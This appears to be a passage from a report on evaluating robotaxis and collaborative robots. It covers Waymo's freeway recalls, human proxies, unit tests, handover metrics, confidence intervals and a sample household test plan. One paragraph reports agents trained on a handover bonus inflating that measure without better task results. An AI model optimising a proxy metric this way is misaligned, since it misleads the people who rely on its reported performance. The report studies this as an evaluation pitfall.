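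California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the freeway driving of Waymo's driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country as well, but continued rides on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas.

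Waymo said the incidents flagged by the department had caused no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated incidents", while the regulator called them recurring. The regulator's description fits the record better, because the cars made the same kind of mistake in two states and again after two software updates.

The two November recalls each appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. The second recall follows a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains. A human driver would normally assume that an instruction to stop still applied when a van passed in front of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software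 for this problem on 6 November. As of 30 November, Rivers reports, it was still working on a lasting remedy for the freeway problem and was keeping its cars off freeways.

### A low average and a recurring failure

Waymo's cars can crash much less than people do and still fail repeatedly at closed lanes, because an overall rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a lane closure, and that a robotaxi crashes there at 100 times the average human rate, or 406 times per million miles. On all other roads it has 1.28 crashes per million miles. Its overall rate is then

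0.9999 × 1.28 + 0.0001 × 406 ≈ 1.32

which is still 67% below the human average. Someone who looked only at that figure could not tell that the car was extremely dangerous to road workers.

The 11 cars in the autumn closed-lane incidents drove through construction zones without hitting anyone, so the incidents did not raise the crash rate. But 11 harmless entries are too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance that all 11 cars hit nobody. The true risk could be anywhere below 24%, or even somewhat higher, because cars that enter the same zone on the same day don't provide independent evidence.

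At least 18 of the entries in 2026 happened on four days. Those clusters point to another difference from human drivers. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will usually get it right, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until somebody moves the cones or stops the fleet. Seven mistakes by one policy at one site count the same in the crash rate as seven by unrelated drivers in different places, although seven cars in one night are far worse for a road crew.

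A fleet of robotaxis is closer to the robot in the opening section that clears nine doorways in ten but always fails at the same one than to the other robot with the same success rate. Its operator can likewise keep it away from the place where it fails, as Waymo did by leaving the freeways. This works less well for situations that can arise on any street. Waymo had to recall its cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

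School buses are even harder to avoid, because they run every school day on city streets, which remain open to the cars, unlike freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software late in 2025. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, because most of the known violations happened after it.

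## How to measure reliability in interactive tasks

Waymo's crash rates are based on hundreds of millions of miles of driving among strangers. A company that makes household robots may have data from only a few hundred handovers before its first sale. What it can learn from these trials depends on who the robot's partner is, which conditions vary, what the testers score and how many they run.

### Choosing the partner

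Cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents, is the easiest test to run because it needs no people or recordings of them. But it usually pairs agents trained by the same method, which may share habits that unfamiliar partners lack. Kang and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods, and most scored much lower than in ordinary cross-play.

An agent can have a small gap between its scores with its own copies and with strangers because it does badly with everyone. This happened in Forced Coordination, the *Overcooked* kitchen that separates the cooks, where Kang and colleagues' agents trained with an entropy-rewarded population scored 38 with their own copies and 43 with strangers. Agents trained with state blocking had a larger gap but scored far higher, at 193 and 160. Some kitchens can't be used to detect a gap. In Asymmetric Advantages, even ordinary self-play agents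 scored 500 with their own copies and 499 with strangers.

Human proxies, which imitate recorded play, are closer to real partners but can get stuck. Carroll and colleagues found that their imitation models sometimes kept repeating one action, such as walking into each other. An agent's score with such a proxy depends partly on how well it gets the proxy moving again, which it rarely has to do with real partners.

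Researchers can check a human proxy before relying on it. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes proxies for human players of the card game Hanabi and tests them with simpler models that only copy recorded human games. These models follow human conventions but play badly in situations missing from the recordings. They scored much higher with the proxies than with copies of themselves, so the proxies evidently play well and use compatible conventions. The check is indirect because it uses imitation models instead of people.

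In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the same four agents with copies of themselves, with human proxies and with people. They recruited 36 students, 23 of whom did not know *Overcooked*. COLE and HSP also train an agent with a varied population of partners.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: own copy | Counter Circuit: proxy | Counter Circuit: people | Forced Coordination: own copy | Forced Coordination: proxy | Forced Coordination: people |
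|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| Entropy-rewarded population | 100 | 140 | 50 | 140 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 | 100 | 180 | 61 |
| Fictitious co-play | 60 | 100 | 23 | 80 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP scored highest with the proxy but came third with people, while COLE tied for last with the proxy and came first with people. Across the four agents, the correlation between proxy scores and human scores is −0.14 in Counter Circuit and 0.82 in Forced Coordination. Four agents are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the Counter Circuit results show that the agent that scores highest with a proxy can differ from the one that scores highest with people.

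Fictitious co-play came last or joint last in all six columns, so cross-play and proxies identified the weakest agent. Rankings from proxies also tend to match rankings from people when one method is far ahead. Kang and colleagues' state blocking came first with both proxies and people, as did Zhang and colleagues' method of varying partners and kitchens together. A developer can reasonably use cross-play and proxies to discard weak agents, but should choose among the rest by testing them with people.

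### Situations that an average misses

Ordinary test games rarely include unusual situations. If a situation arises in one game in 200, a tester who runs 100 games has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If it does arise once and the agent scores nothing in that game, its average score falls by only about 1%.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where they are small checks that a program does the right thing in one specific case. The developer thinks of something unusual that a partner might do, or an unusual state of the kitchen, and checks whether the agent responds reasonably. VentureBeat's *Researchers propose using the game Overcooked to benchmark collaborative AI systems* gives examples such as plates left on the counters, or a partner who stands still because they are thinking or have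 left the keyboard. A sensible agent should deliver the waiting soup itself when its partner has been idle for a while, and move aside for a partner who is carrying an ingredient.

Knott and colleagues used their tests to compare three ways of making agents more robust. They report that the tests revealed effects that average reward generally did not.

A unit test for a physical robot needs a starting situation, a script for the partner, a list of acceptable outcomes and a time limit. For example, a robot is handing a mug to a person, who takes hold of it and then freezes because someone has called their name. The robot passes if it neither lets go nor pulls for the next ten seconds. The list should allow for more than one good response, or the test will penalise a robot for solving the problem another way.

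Developers can write tests only for situations they think of, but a search for partners that make the agent fail can find others. For example, *Adversarial Policies* (2019) kept the agent under test fixed and trained an opponent by trial and error to make it lose.

The same search needs a restriction when the task is cooperative. A partner trained only to lower the team's score would simply stand in the doorway, and no robot could do well with it. Testers can instead look for partners with whom the robot does much worse than some other robot could. In the report's earlier notation, they look for a partner policy ρ that makes this difference large:

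max over π′ of J(π′, ρ, m) − J(π, ρ, m)

Here π is the robot under test and π′ is any other policy. Suppose one partner does nothing, so even the best possible robot scores only 60, and the robot under test scores 55, a difference of 5. If another partner leaves ingredients on the counter for the robot to collect, the best possible score might be 200. If the robot under test ignores the ingredients and scores 80, the difference is 120, so the search would select the second partner.

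This search takes a lot of computation, because the testers have to train a new agent for each candidate partner to estimate the best possible score with that partner. They should also restrict the candidates to partners that behave as a person plausibly might. A failure found in this way shows that a problem exists but not how often it will occur.

### When total reward hides poor coordination

A team's reward in *Overcooked* depends on how many soups it delivers, regardless of who makes them. In the Counter Circuit layout, one cook can do all the work while the other stands idle. A team can therefore get a respectable score because the person works hard, even if their partner is useless.

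Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation separately by counting what this section calls useful handovers. A useful handover meets three conditions:

- One player's action makes a later action by the other possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up.
- The object ends up contributing to the goal, for example as part of a finished soup.
- The object does not return to the giver in the same state.

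In games with people, the team's reward correlated strongly with useful handovers in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). The strong correlation is largely due to the kitchen's layout, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. At 20 points a soup, the averages for all four agents work out to 3.9 to 4.0 useful handovers per soup, which is about the minimum of four. In Counter Circuit, where handovers are optional, the figure ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. COLE earned the most there with people but had only about one useful handover for every two soups.

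An agent ignoring what a person offers is a more worrying sign of poor teamwork than a low number of handovers, because two cooks can sensibly work side by side. In Counter Circuit, the agents did not take up 70 to 98% of the handovers that people started, compared with 37 to 41% in Forced Coordination. These percentages may overstate the problem, because they also count cases where a person puts down an onion to free their hands.

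A scripted partner gives clearer evidence because its purpose is known. Biswas and colleagues programmed one to keep placing onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Agents trained with HSP and fictitious co-play never used the onions and scored zero. The same agents averaged 41 and 23 points with human partners in that kitchen, probably because people noticed that the agent wasn't helping and did more of the work themselves.

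In Kang and colleagues' games with people, the teams with higher output similarly showed less teamwork. Teams delivered 2.6 soups a game with the noisy self-play agent and 1.4 with the agent trained with generated partners, but games with the second agent averaged more passing and receiving actions (2.6, compared with 1.7).

Training agents on a measure of cooperation can increase the measured behaviour without improving task performance. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for useful handovers, agents made more of them but earned about the same task reward as before. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded every handover in games with three agents, the average score fell from 105 to 48 in one kitchen and from 177 to 108 in another. The third condition above would have ruled out the pointless passing back and forth described earlier. But even a well-designed measure becomes less useful as an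 independent check once agents have trained on it.

### Collisions, timing and questionnaires

Fluency is how smoothly two partners work together. Hoffman (2007), in *Ensemble*, measured it in a simulated factory where a person brought parts and a robot used tools to assemble them into carts. The thesis compares a robot that only reacted with one that anticipated the person's actions, measuring how much the two partners moved at the same time, how long the person was idle and how long the robot took to use a part. Kang and colleagues also measure collisions per delivery, where a collision is a move that the other player blocks.

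| Measure | How to calculate it | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per delivery | Blocked moves divided by deliveries | It falls when a team delivers more, even if the partners collide just as often |
| Human idle time | Share of the task during which the person is inactive | Waiting may be the right thing to do |
| Concurrent activity | Share of the task during which both partners are active | Partners who ignore each other can both stay busy |
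| Delay | Time from the end of the person's step to the start of the robot's next step | A robot that snatches objects has a very short delay |

Suppose a task takes 60 seconds. The person is active for 40 seconds, the robot for 45, and both at once for 30. Human idle time is 20/60, or 33%, and concurrent activity is 30/60, or 50%. Neither is active for the remaining 5 seconds, perhaps because each is waiting for the other.

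Collisions per delivery can make one team look safer than another just because it delivers more. In Kang and colleagues' study, teams delivered 1.2 soups a game with the self-play agent and 2.9 with the state-blocking agent. If both teams had collided six times a game, the measure would be 5.0 for the first and 2.1 for the second. That may be a fair way to compare efficiency, but a person working with a real robot would be hit six times in either case. Tests of physical robots should also report collisions per hour and how hard the collisions were.

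Questionnaires can reveal what these measures miss, such as whether the person felt ignored. Kang and colleagues asked people after every game how far they agreed that they and the AI had "coordinated well as a team". *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes separate questionnaires on workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction after each four-minute round. Sheng and Paleja's participants answered only after playing in three kitchens with the same agent, so their ratings can't show which kitchen caused a problem.

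Timing and collision records can show when coordination broke down, but not whether the person minded. High idle time might annoy someone who wants to finish quickly but please someone who bought a robot to avoid the work. People can also dislike a partner that scores well, as the Hanabi players did with their highest-scoring partner. Testers therefore need to measure both performance and people's opinions of the robot, and should look closely at cases where the two conflict.

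### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes 18 of 20 handovers. Its observed success rate is 90%, but the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The usual formula for a rough 95% interval gives 77 to 103%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval works better with small numbers:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. A robot that fails 30% of the time and one that fails 3% of the time could both plausibly produce this result.

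A short test can be misleading. In simulated tests by Wang and colleagues, a robot policy for rinsing a sink succeeded in all of its first ten attempts but only four of the next ten. Stopping after ten attempts would have given a success rate of 100%, while the full set gives 70%, with an interval from 48 to 86%.

Comparing two robots takes more trials than many people expect. If their true success rates are 90% and 80%, a tester needs about 200 separate trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

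Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a robot fails with probability q on each independent trial, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 0.01. Three hundred perfect trials are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. For a robot that makes 20 handovers a day, that would mean a failure every five days on average. To rule out failure rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

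Repeated trials with the same person or in the same room provide less information than the same number of trials spread across many people and rooms. Kang and colleagues' 40 participants played 1,400 games, but those games sample only 40 people's habits. If an agent works badly with left-handed people, for example, more games with right-handed participants would not reveal the problem.

### Paired and blind comparisons

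Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by pairing them. Wang and colleagues paired runs under normal conditions with runs under changed conditions, and gave both runs in each pair the same random seed, the number that fixes the policy's random choices. Without a shared seed, the policy produced different movements even when nothing else had changed.

With the camera turned by up to 6 degrees, 21 of the 80 pairs of runs went from success to failure and 6 went from failure to success. The success rate therefore fell by (21 − 6)/80, or about 19 percentage points. The standard error of this drop, calculated from the pairs, is 6.1 points, compared with 7.4 if the two sets of runs had been unrelated. Without pairing, a tester would have needed about 45% more trials for the same precision.

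Comparing pairs also reveals changes that cancel out in the average, as they did when the camera turned only slightly. But a changed outcome doesn't always reflect a specific weakness to camera angle, because any tiny disturbance may change how a long task turns out. Testers could measure this background instability by running the unchanged task twice with different seeds.

In studies with people, pairing means that each person works with both robots. In the Pipeline kitchen, Sheng and Paleja compared their steering agent with the one trained with generated partners. Only ten people took part, but the p-value was 0.0039 after correction for two comparisons. That is the smallest value the test can produce with ten people, so all ten evidently scored higher with the steering agent. A small paired study can therefore give strong evidence when the difference is large and consistent.

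People improve with practice, so testers should vary which robot comes first. They should also hide which robot is which from participants, as Kang and colleagues did. With physical robots, the staff shouldn't know either. Someone who knows the new policy is running might place a mug a little more conveniently, or count a wobbly handover as a success. To prevent this, one person can start a randomly chosen policy while another, who doesn't know which it is, arranges the objects and judges the result.

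Blind pairs also make it possible to combine results from several laboratories. The laboratories' tables, lighting and mugs will differ, so their raw success rates are hard to compare. But if each laboratory runs two policies in the same scene and records which did better, both policies face the same difficulties. A standard model then gives each policy a strength s, and assumes that

P(A does better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

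If policy A beats policy B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%, the model predicts that A will beat C in 90%, even if no laboratory has compared the two directly. The prediction can fail if the policies are good at different tasks, for example if A is best with mugs and C with drawers. Rankings also don't show whether any of the policies is good enough to use, so laboratories should also record successes and injuries.

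### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but it helps only if the results carry over to real robots. In studies described earlier, legible motion helped users less in physical tests than in simulation, and messages between drivers increased turn-taking far more with physical cars than with virtual ones. Wang and colleagues tested only in simulation and leave open whether real robots would show the same weaknesses.

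To check a simulator, researchers can test several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates. A high correlation means that policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, but the success rates themselves may still differ. If four policies score 90, 80, 70 and 60% in simulation and 60, 50, 40 and 30% in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the simulator overstates every success rate by 30 points.

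The choice of policies can also inflate the correlation. Here is an invented example:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 71% |
| B | 82% | 68% |
| C | 84% | 72% |
| D | 86% | 69% |
| E | 10% | 5% |

The correlation across all five policies is above 0.99, but it falls to −0.14 without E, which barely works. A developer could use this simulator to tell a working policy from a broken one, but not to choose among A, B, C and D. With only six policies, even a correlation of 0.9 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.99.

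Some developers replace the hand-built simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. They then do not have to program the physics of objects such as cloth and cupboards. But the network may predict poorly when a policy does something absent from the network's training data, which is when a tester most needs to know what would happen. For example, it might show a gripper picking up a mug that would have slipped in reality.

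People are even harder to predict than the rest of the world. The next-state predictions of Zhang and colleagues' agent matched real people's movements in *Overcooked* better than chance, but were less accurate for people who scored lower. If larger world models have the same weakness, they will be least reliable for novices and confused partners, who are probably the people most likely to have trouble with a robot.

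A simulator can help testers find possible failures, because they can repeat the worst cases on a real robot. Its results are much weaker evidence that a robot is safe. A simulator that correctly ranks robot arms on tasks without a person needs a separate check before anyone relies on it for handovers, because the person's reactions affect the result.

### A test for a household robot

Suppose a company wants to know how reliably its kitchen robot passes objects to people. Before the test, it defines a successful handover as one in which the person receives the object they asked for within 20 seconds, nobody drops it, and the robot never pushes harder than a set limit. The company also fixes the number of trials and the rules for excluding trials, because exclusions can change the conclusion, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' study.

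The robot has practised with the company's staff in a flat at its laboratory. To separate the effects of new people and new homes, the company tests all four combinations. These success rates are invented:

| | Laboratory flat | New homes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 96% | 84% |
| New people | 90% | 66% |

New people alone lower the success rate by 6 points, and new homes alone lower it by 12. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 78%, but it is 66%. The company would have missed this extra 12-point loss if it had only tested each change separately. Some of the new people should be visitors to the home where they meet the robot, because residents know where everything is and staff don't.

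For the main test, the company recruits 30 households that played no part in development, with two people in each. Each person does five handovers at the first meeting, for a total of 300. If all 300 succeed, the earlier calculation suggests a failure rate below about 1%. But this assumes failures occur at random across handovers. If the robot fails consistently in certain homes, perhaps because of a glass worktop, the company has tested only 30 independent cases. Even if none of those homes has a failure, the robot could still have this problem in nearly one home in ten. To rule that out, the company should test more homes rather than add handovers in the same ones.

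The company then returns once a week for four weeks. It reports the first session separately, because later results mix the robot's original ability with what the partners have learned about each other. If performance improves, the company can find out who has adapted by pairing the experienced residents with a robot reset to its original state, and the experienced robot with people who have never used it. If the residents do well with the reset robot, they have probably learned to work around its habits. If the experienced robot does worse with newcomers than it originally did, it has become too specialised. During one visit, the second resident should take over halfway through a task, since families often do this.

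At every visit, the company records delays, idle time and collisions, and each person fills in a short questionnaire. The company also records how often people repeat a request, move an object to help the robot or give up. Without these counts, the robot could get credit for successes that depended on a patient partner.

Unit tests cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Trained staff act them out with light, unbreakable objects:

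| What the person does | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
| Takes hold of the mug, then freezes | Keep holding without pulling |
| Lets go too early | Keep the mug upright and offer it again |
| Leans across the camera's view | Slow down or stop until the view is clear |
| Walks away during the handover | Put the mug down somewhere safe, or wait |
| Reaches for the mug at the same time as someone else | Stop and ask who wants it |

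The company also searches in simulation for other partner behaviours that make the robot fail, discards those no person would show, and acts out the rest with the real robot. Each failure it finds becomes a unit test for the next version of the software. The company should hide some of the new cases from the developers so that they can't train the robot specifically to pass them.

The company should report the result of each unit test separately, because an average could hide a situation where the robot always spills hot coffee on someone.
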